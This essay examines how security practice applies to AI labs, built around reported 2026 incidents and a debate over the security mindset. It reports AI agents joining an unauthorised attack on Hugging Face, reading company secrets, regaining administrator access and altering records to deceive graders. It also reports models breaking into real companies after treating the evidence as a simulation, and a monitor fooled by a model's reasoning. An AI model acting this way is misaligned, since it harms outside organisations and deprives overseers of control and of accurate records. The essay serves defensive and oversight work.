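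The agents' behaviour also varied in ways that a conventional investigation could miss. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and left, while others noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and then took part. In a human gang, investigators would look for differences in character or background, but explaining why copies of the same model behave so differently takes experiments as well as forensics.

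METR and OpenAI don't quite agree about concealment. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records it studied, all of them small. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. They may have been describing different records, but the discrepancy matters because both relied heavily on them to explain the incident.

The outside investigation also had limits. OpenAI excluded the causes in training, the safeguards and the extent of the break-in from its scope, and could remove confidential details from the report. METR wrote that the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often unreliable".

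They also couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had already shut the model down and locked away its files, which is sensible after a break-in. But researchers who want to know whether a model would do something again need to run it under different conditions. METR has asked to be able to do this in future investigations, and to have access to training data and staff. Labs therefore need a secure place to study a dangerous model after an incident, much as security firms study computer viruses on isolated machines.

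### The four Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's investigation shows most clearly why security knowledge alone isn't enough, because the company changed its mind about what caused the incidents. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July by searching 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August, while collecting records for METR, and disclosed it in September. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

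All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.
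- An internal research model searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation, and someone had left a connection open. A security team would naturally reach the same diagnosis, and the obvious repair is to close the connection.

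By September, Anthropic had decided that the models were also at fault. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, changing the evidence it saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise real systems as real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had been reckless.

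A separate case supports the second diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so the actions couldn't be blamed on a connection left open by mistake.

The security flaw is still worth fixing first. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four incidents, and engineers can isolate a machine much faster than anyone can change how a model reasons. But isolation doesn't help once a model has legitimate access to the internet, as most useful agents do. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wider access to records and staff than it had at OpenAI.

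To combine the two kinds of knowledge, OpenAI now sends its most serious alerts to both security engineers and researchers at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless research, but that seems much less harmful than another break-in.

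### Protecting model files and handling insider risk

A model's weights are the numbers produced by its training. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model without the monitoring and account checks that normally apply to it. Foreign intelligence services, rival companies and criminals have clear reasons to steal these files, and an employee could help them or act alone.

Security professionals have defended against the same kinds of attackers for decades, so most of their methods carry over unchanged. They encrypt files, restrict access to them, require a second person's approval for copying, log every use and investigate unusual downloads. After the July break-in, OpenAI similarly moved the model's files to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began replacing the encryption keys. An engineer who had protected a bank's records or a defence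 contractor's designs could do most of this with little knowledge of AI.

A rival can steal a model's capabilities without taking any files, by collecting its answers in bulk and using them to train a model of its own. Anthropic treats this practice, unauthorised distillation, as one of seven types of misuse, and it was the only type in the September report that involved the company's most capable models. Access controls on the files don't prevent it. The lab has to recognise when someone is using apparently ordinary questions to collect training material, which takes some knowledge of how people train models.

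AI agents bring a larger change, because they are starting to resemble insiders. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which summarises METR's findings, reports that agents at the labs often have permissions comparable to employees'. METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee agents. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store, including credentials for the security monitoring system.

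Limiting access works for agents much as it does for people. Earlier on 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator control by using key material that previous agents had left behind. Security teams know this problem from former employees whose passwords still work. The remedy in both cases is to replace the keys and make new ones expire quickly.

Vetting is harder to transfer. An employer can check a person's history and references, and the threat of prison discourages many people from stealing. For a model, the nearest equivalent to a background check is testing before release, and Anthropic acknowledged that its testing did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this serious.

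Requiring a second approver works less well when the approver is another copy of the same model. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because running code on the company's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. Copies of one model share all their training, so they are more likely than two employees to have the same blind spots. A person or a differently trained model should approve important actions.

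Labs can read much of an agent's reasoning, which gives them an advantage over other employers. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A conventional alarm that detects unexpected internet connections doesn't rely on the model's reasoning, so labs need both types of monitoring.

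### How well each practice suits each kind of risk

The table gives a judgement on each practice for observed risks such as cyberattacks, measured risks such as help with biological weapons, and forecast risks such as severe loss of control.

| Practice | Observed | Measured | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Strong, because past attackers provide a check | Useful, but needs a domain expert and has few real cases | Weak on motive and likelihood, useful for planning containment |
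| Red teaming | Strong at finding flaws | Good for testing refusals, limited for judging real-world harm | Good for testing safeguards, weak evidence of how a model would really behave |
| Incident response | Strong on containment, but needs behaviour experts to explain a model's actions | Useful for stopping suspicious users | Useful for mild incidents and drills, possibly too late for a severe case |
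| Protecting files and insider risk | Strong | Strong | Strong against human thieves, only partial against the lab's own agents |

Protecting files works best because it depends least on the type of harm. A lab can protect a model from theft without knowing whether the thief wants it for hacking or for biology.

Incident response assumes that an organisation can still act after something has gone wrong, which may not be true of a severe loss of control. The best time to respond to that risk is when a minor warning appears, such as the alert of 27 June, when stopping one test would have caused little disruption. To use such a warning, a lab needs someone on duty who understands what the agents are doing and has the authority to stop them.

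## Does the security way of thinking fit AI systems?

An AI lab can copy the methods of security teams without hiring anyone from security. The security mindset is harder to copy. It is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, rather than whether it works in normal use. Some people in AI safety consider this habit essential to their work, while others think it misleads researchers about which problems are hard.

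Discussions of the security way of thinking usually start with Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier remembers opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card for ordering live ants by mail. His friend was surprised that a company would mail ants, but Schneier noticed that it would send them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

Schneier argues that designers need to learn to think like attackers, who look for ways to make things fail. Designers concentrate on making things work, and he thinks those who never take the attacker's view will miss most security problems. He also speculates that this mindset is much harder to teach than a technical subject such as cryptography. If he is right, a lab should hire people for the mindset and teach them machine learning afterwards.

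Several of his readers objected that good engineers study failure too. One of them, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that accidents are often far more common than attacks, so the engineer's advice may be more useful in practice. When a model breaks into another company's systems to finish a task, the failure is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack.

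### The case for applying it to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. He starts with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them made the program misbehave, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might. Yudkowsky considers the attacker's search more important than the malice, because any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states that its designers never imagined.

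He divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The deeper one is removing assumptions that a system's safety depends on. To protect a file of passwords, an ordinary paranoid encrypts it and hides the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because a thief who can read the whole disk gets all of them. The deeper solution is to store only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The computer can still check a password, but a thief who reads the file can't use the hashes to log in.

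Yudkowsky's argument for AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A strong search finds weaknesses that ordinary testing misses.
2. A very capable AI system carries out strong searches.
3. Its developers can't imagine everything that such a search will find, so blocking the dangers they have thought of isn't enough.
4. Therefore, they should make the system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible, which requires the deeper skill.

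His example is an AI that improves itself overnight. Developers could argue about how fast it might improve, or they could make it stop after a set amount of improvement until a person approves more. The second design doesn't depend on anyone guessing the speed correctly. OpenAI's new rule of pausing an activity unless staff can quickly rule out a serious alert is somewhat similar, but it only works if there is an alert.

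In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky's fictional expert says that an adviser is not enough for a new kind of system that has to withstand attack. The expert says the project needs three experienced security professionals with high authority, one of them a co-founder, because people who lack the security mindset can't recognise who has it. This requirement would be bad news for labs that recruit security experts years after their founding, but Yudkowsky's only support for it is an invented story about a company whose drones buy and sell goods.

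A security professional who writes as elspood gave a more practical version in *Security Mindset* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on two decades of attacking and defending software. His premises are that software rarely has a protection unless someone designed it, that the industry still can't write secure software after decades of practice, and that AI alignment is much harder, with few chances to learn from real failures. He concludes that developers should expect an advanced AI to be dangerous unless they have planned for as many kinds of failure as they can imagine.

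His most useful evidence is about organisations. The best predictor of how many security flaws a company's software had was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded security. Most engineers never acquired the mindset, but one or two "champions" greatly improved a team's chances of producing secure software. This suggests that a lab can benefit from a few security people without having one as a founder.

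The argument from insecure software to human extinction is much weaker. In elspood's own example, the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered. When readers questioned the parallel, he agreed that alignment is "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways".

### The case against

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of AI catastrophe at around 5%, made the best-known objection to applying security thinking to AI in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that intuitions from one field help in another only if the two are alike, and that machine learning is unlike computer security. He adds that no intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in the training process. He concludes that a security background is a poor guide to which alignment research is hard or promising.

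Pope gives several examples of how well neural networks tolerate changes. Researchers can swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks, add the resulting weight changes together and get one model that is good at several of them. By contrast, swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a serious security flaw.

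These examples show that models tolerate arbitrary changes. Yudkowsky's imaginary program also tolerates random inputs almost perfectly, but an attacker can still break it. So a system's tolerance of random changes is weak evidence about whether someone deliberately looking for failures will find them.

Pope is more persuasive about pessimists' record in machine learning. Yudkowsky cited generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, as an idea too delicate to have worked on the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, got them working in less than 24 hours. Many experts in statistics also wrongly expected very large networks to memorise their training data and learn nothing general. One reader replied that others may have tried similar networks and failed, and that Goodfellow may just have been unusually good.

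The same reader argued that security differs from ordinary software engineering in "whether the system is thinking back". Pope agreed that developers who had created a misaligned AI would need a security mindset to deal with it, but said that training itself doesn't think back. The reader answered that developers need that mindset earlier, when they choose what to reward, because that choice determines whether they end up with an opponent. Most of the disagreement depends on how often ordinary training produces a model that works against its developers, which they never settled.

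### Patches and retraining

When a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, a tester can confirm that the flaw is gone. A lab usually addresses a model's unwanted behaviour by training the model further, which makes the behaviour less likely in situations similar to the training examples. The behaviour may still return in a different situation or form.

This contrast is less clear in practice, because software developers also sometimes block individual attacks without fixing the underlying flaw. Every year, elspood reported the same flaw to one client, whose website let attackers run their own code in other visitors' browsers. The client kept writing filters against his latest attack and never fixed the way the site displayed text from users. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* likewise criticises AI developers for patching a particular jailbreak and leaving many similar ones open.

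Software engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws. Web applications stopped having buffer overflows (flaws that attackers commonly use to take control of a program) when their developers stopped managing memory directly. elspood found a practical way to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80% of web flaws. Nobody can yet do this for dishonesty in a language model. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the version before it, although OpenAI had good reason to want a more honest model.

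Labs can prevent a whole class of failures by restricting a model's surroundings. For example, an agent on a machine with no network connection can't attack another company, however it reasons. A security engineer is therefore right to look for a fix that covers the whole class. But it would be a mistake to assume that a problem in the model's own behaviour has been fixed because the model passed a second test.

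### Failures that come in rates

Penetration testers learn to treat a single way in as a failure of the whole system. Machine-learning researchers usually measure how often a model fails and try to lower that rate. Pope thinks the second approach suits alignment. He argues that attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, whereas a training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution.

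The 1% chance of a bad model matters more than Pope allows. If the world's labs trained 20 major models a year with such a method, the chance that at least one turned out badly would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a year. Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another. If their faults were independent, both models would be bad in only one of every 10,000 pairs. But labs use similar data and methods, so the faults probably aren't independent, just as seven keys on one disk aren't much safer than two.

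Parts of the security profession already tolerate some rate of loss. A reader of Yudkowsky's sequel who had seen fraud prevention while at a consulting firm pointed out that companies accept some fraud every year because it is a tiny fraction of their costs. This is sensible when each loss is small and the company can repay the victim, but less so for harms that OpenAI defines by thousands of deaths.

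The incidents of 2026 show why an average rate can mislead. Anthropic's first search found three serious break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. That would be a very low fraud rate for a bank, but each of these failures gave a model access to a real organisation's systems. An average can also hide failures that occur together. If each of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board had independently had a 1% chance of joining the attack on Hugging Face, about 12 would have joined, but about 700 did. The agents shared their training and could read one another's messages, and many had impossible tasks.

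Labs therefore have to measure both how common failures are overall and the conditions in which they become common. Experience with fraud or spam is probably better preparation for this than experience with penetration testing. Neither field offers a simple score. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) describes 30 years of progress in software security, from external testing of programs to standards for how companies develop them. It argues that similar methods should work for AI, but that there will still be no "security meter".

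### When the danger comes from the model

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies without a malicious user, so Pope's reassurance from 2023 no longer holds. Pope wrote, fairly at the time, that ChatGPT's users were trying to break its rules and that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself.

The models did not all behave like human intruders, however. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and found no sign that they had tried to hide it, whereas a spy inside a company would have covered their tracks. A security team that looks mainly for stealth could miss recklessness, even when a model writes its reasoning down. Some of OpenAI's agents, though, did alter records to deceive an automated scorer.

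Yudkowsky's account fits these events better than the idea of a hostile insider does. The agents were searching hard for a way to complete a task, and that search led them into other people's computers without any need for malice. His argument therefore doesn't depend on models secretly plotting against people, the idea that many machine-learning researchers find hardest to believe.

The incidents also support Pope on one point. He wrote that the way to prevent bad behaviour is to avoid rewarding it in training, and admitted that this isn't easy. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally rewarded cheating similar to what its agents did. A lab needs people who understand training to find and correct such a mistake, and a career studying criminals is little help with that.

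For work on loss of control, the most useful part of a security background is probably the expectation that a capable agent will find gaps in its restrictions. Assumptions about why it does so, or whether it will try to hide, transfer less well.

### A threat that may never arrive

Security professionals assume that any large system has flaws somebody could exploit, and that somebody will try. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) defends the first assumption as a general principle for large software. For a company on the internet, both have overwhelming support. The first applies just as well to AI models, since nobody designed their billions of weights one by one. The second assumption is uncertain for severe loss of control, because a model that works persistently against human control may never exist.

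In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They expected evidence but found vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They have an interest in rejecting the book's argument, because critics have told them that their own work will destroy the world, but they are right that an analogy with hackers can't establish that there will be an attacker.

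Security work can also encourage people to exaggerate threats, because they may lose their jobs for missing a real attack but usually only waste money by preparing for an imaginary one. The profession partly corrects for this by expecting anyone who reports a flaw to demonstrate it. AI researchers can't demonstrate a catastrophe in advance, but they can demonstrate steps towards one, such as a model getting past a monitor.

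Events in 2026 support the case for preparing early, since models have now got past the barriers around them, as OpenAI had warned they might. The more extreme forecast, that people will permanently lose control, has not come true, and these milder incidents don't show how likely it is.

Labs can justify many precautions without settling whether models will turn on their developers. A 2025 paper, *Perspective: Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety*, recommends that biosecurity follow cybersecurity in assuming that some attacks will get through, since lists of known threats can't stop a new pathogen. In an AI lab, the same assumption leads to narrow permissions and passwords that expire quickly, which also protect against thieves and careless staff. Halting a large training run is harder to justify this way because most of the benefit depends on the threat from the model being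 real.

### Safety engineering as the alternative

Labs could also hire people who make aircraft and nuclear plants safe, since they have long experience with unintended harm. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose work has included software for nuclear plants, argued in a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits that AI developers confuse safety with security. A safety assessment examines how a system could harm the people and things around it, while a security assessment examines how somebody could attack the system. A chatbot that withstands every attack might still fail a safety assessment because it gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user.

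Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades studying accidents in which no one meant any harm. She and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. In some cases, an operator corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software left the machine in a dangerous state. An earlier model had the same flaw, but physical devices prevented it from giving an overdose. The manufacturer left these devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

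After one of the early overdoses, the manufacturer replaced a suspect switch and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed because the switch was not the main problem. Leveson concluded that correcting one fault at a time is not enough, and that investigators should examine the whole system, including its managers and operators.

Her later method, called STPA, begins with the losses a system must avoid. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information each controller receives. For every action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to take it, leave it out, take it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. Accidents often happen because a controller has a false picture of the system.

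This describes Anthropic's incidents well, since the staff believed the test machines were offline. An STPA analyst would ask what happens if that belief is wrong, who would notice, and how quickly they could stop the test. The analyst wouldn't need to decide whether the model was hostile. In 2014, Leveson and William Young recommended the same approach for security, because controlling a system's dangerous states is often easier than predicting its attackers.

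Some security specialists would welcome methods from industrial safety. *Cybersecurity Has Much to Learn from Industrial Safety Planning* recommends the hazard and operability study, in which a team of specialists goes through an industrial plant's design and works out how each part could depart from what its designers intended. But it warns that safety scenarios often begin with an error or a breakdown, while cyber threats come from deliberate adversaries. Unlike a worn valve, an AI agent trying to finish an impossible task might look for a gap that inspectors missed.

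Safety engineers also learn much of their skill from accidents. Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* cites Dug Song, who founded the security company Duo, as saying that planes crash in the same way only once or twice. Investigators recover the flight recorders and manufacturers change the design, whereas companies suffer the same kind of breach again and again. The article expresses the same frustration but rejects the comparison between the two fields. Even aviation's approach has a limit when the accident is losing control of an AI system, because people must survive the accident and still be able to change the design.

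Nuclear engineers analysed meltdowns before any commercial power plant had suffered one. A 1975 US government study combined the failure rates of valves, pumps and operators to estimate the chance of a serious accident. It identified small coolant leaks and human error as important dangers, and both contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. By then, reviewers had found that the study badly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, so it was a better guide to what could go wrong than to how likely it was. An AI lab can expect no better from a similar analysis, because it has no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

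### What each profession tends to miss

Harriet Farlow has worked in machine learning, cybersecurity and national security, including at Australia's signals intelligence agency, and now runs Mileva Security Labs. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), she writes that safety researchers and cybersecurity professionals mean different things by AI security. The researchers want to protect people from highly capable AI systems, while the professionals want to protect their employers from ransomware, data leaks and breaches of regulations. She says the professionals seldom mention loss of control because nobody pays them to work on it, and years of inflated marketing have made them suspicious of claims about AI.

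Farlow is optimistic that security staff can change. Her company teaches them to build a model and then attack it, and she says that by the end they are alarmed about AI safety as well. She sells the course, and people who choose to take it may already be more open to the idea. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected her post under its ban on AI-written text, so some of the wording may not be hers. The post's account of her career does match UNSW BusinessThink's profile of her.

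Even well-trained responders can be slow to suspect the model. OpenAI's responders treated the July attack on an internal service as a case of a compromised server, and Anthropic initially blamed its incidents mostly on a connection left open. Both faults were real and responders knew how to fix them, which made it easy to stop looking for other causes.

Machine-learning researchers are more likely to underestimate a deliberate attacker. In *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research*, Schneier writes that when a stranger shows him a new security design, he first asks, "What has the designer broken?" He asks because anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves. He thinks somebody who has never broken anything has no chance of designing a good system.

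The history of defences for machine-learning models supports him. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Seven relied on an effect that made attacks look harder than they were, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2025, Carlini and a larger group tested 12 newer defences, mostly for language models. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when the group adapted its attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

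The designers weren't careless by the standards of their field, where researchers usually compare methods on a fixed set of examples. But an attacker keeps trying until something works. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the true figure could be higher. OpenAI's other safeguards might still catch the attacker, particularly if they detect repeated attempts.

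Farlow makes the same point about staff who deploy AI. In the interview *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (Pandagle, 2026), she says AI security can't work in practice if the people responsible don't understand how attackers behave.

Carlini's career shows how someone can avoid both sets of blind spots. His field is adversarial machine learning, which studies how an intelligent opponent can make a model fail, so he didn't have to leave security to work on AI. He announced in *Career Update* (2025) that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic for a year to continue this research. His reason, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, was that keeping people safe as AI advances would take a lot of progress soon, more than any one organisation could make alone. According to his MATS profile, he studies the bad things people could do with language models or to them. Aleksander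 Madry, OpenAI's first head of Preparedness, came from the same field.

Few people have that background, but a machine-learning team can adopt part of the habit. When elspood worked with software developers, he asked them to add at least three "abuser stories" to the description of every new feature, explaining how somebody might misuse it. For an AI agent, one of these stories could describe how the agent itself might misuse the feature.
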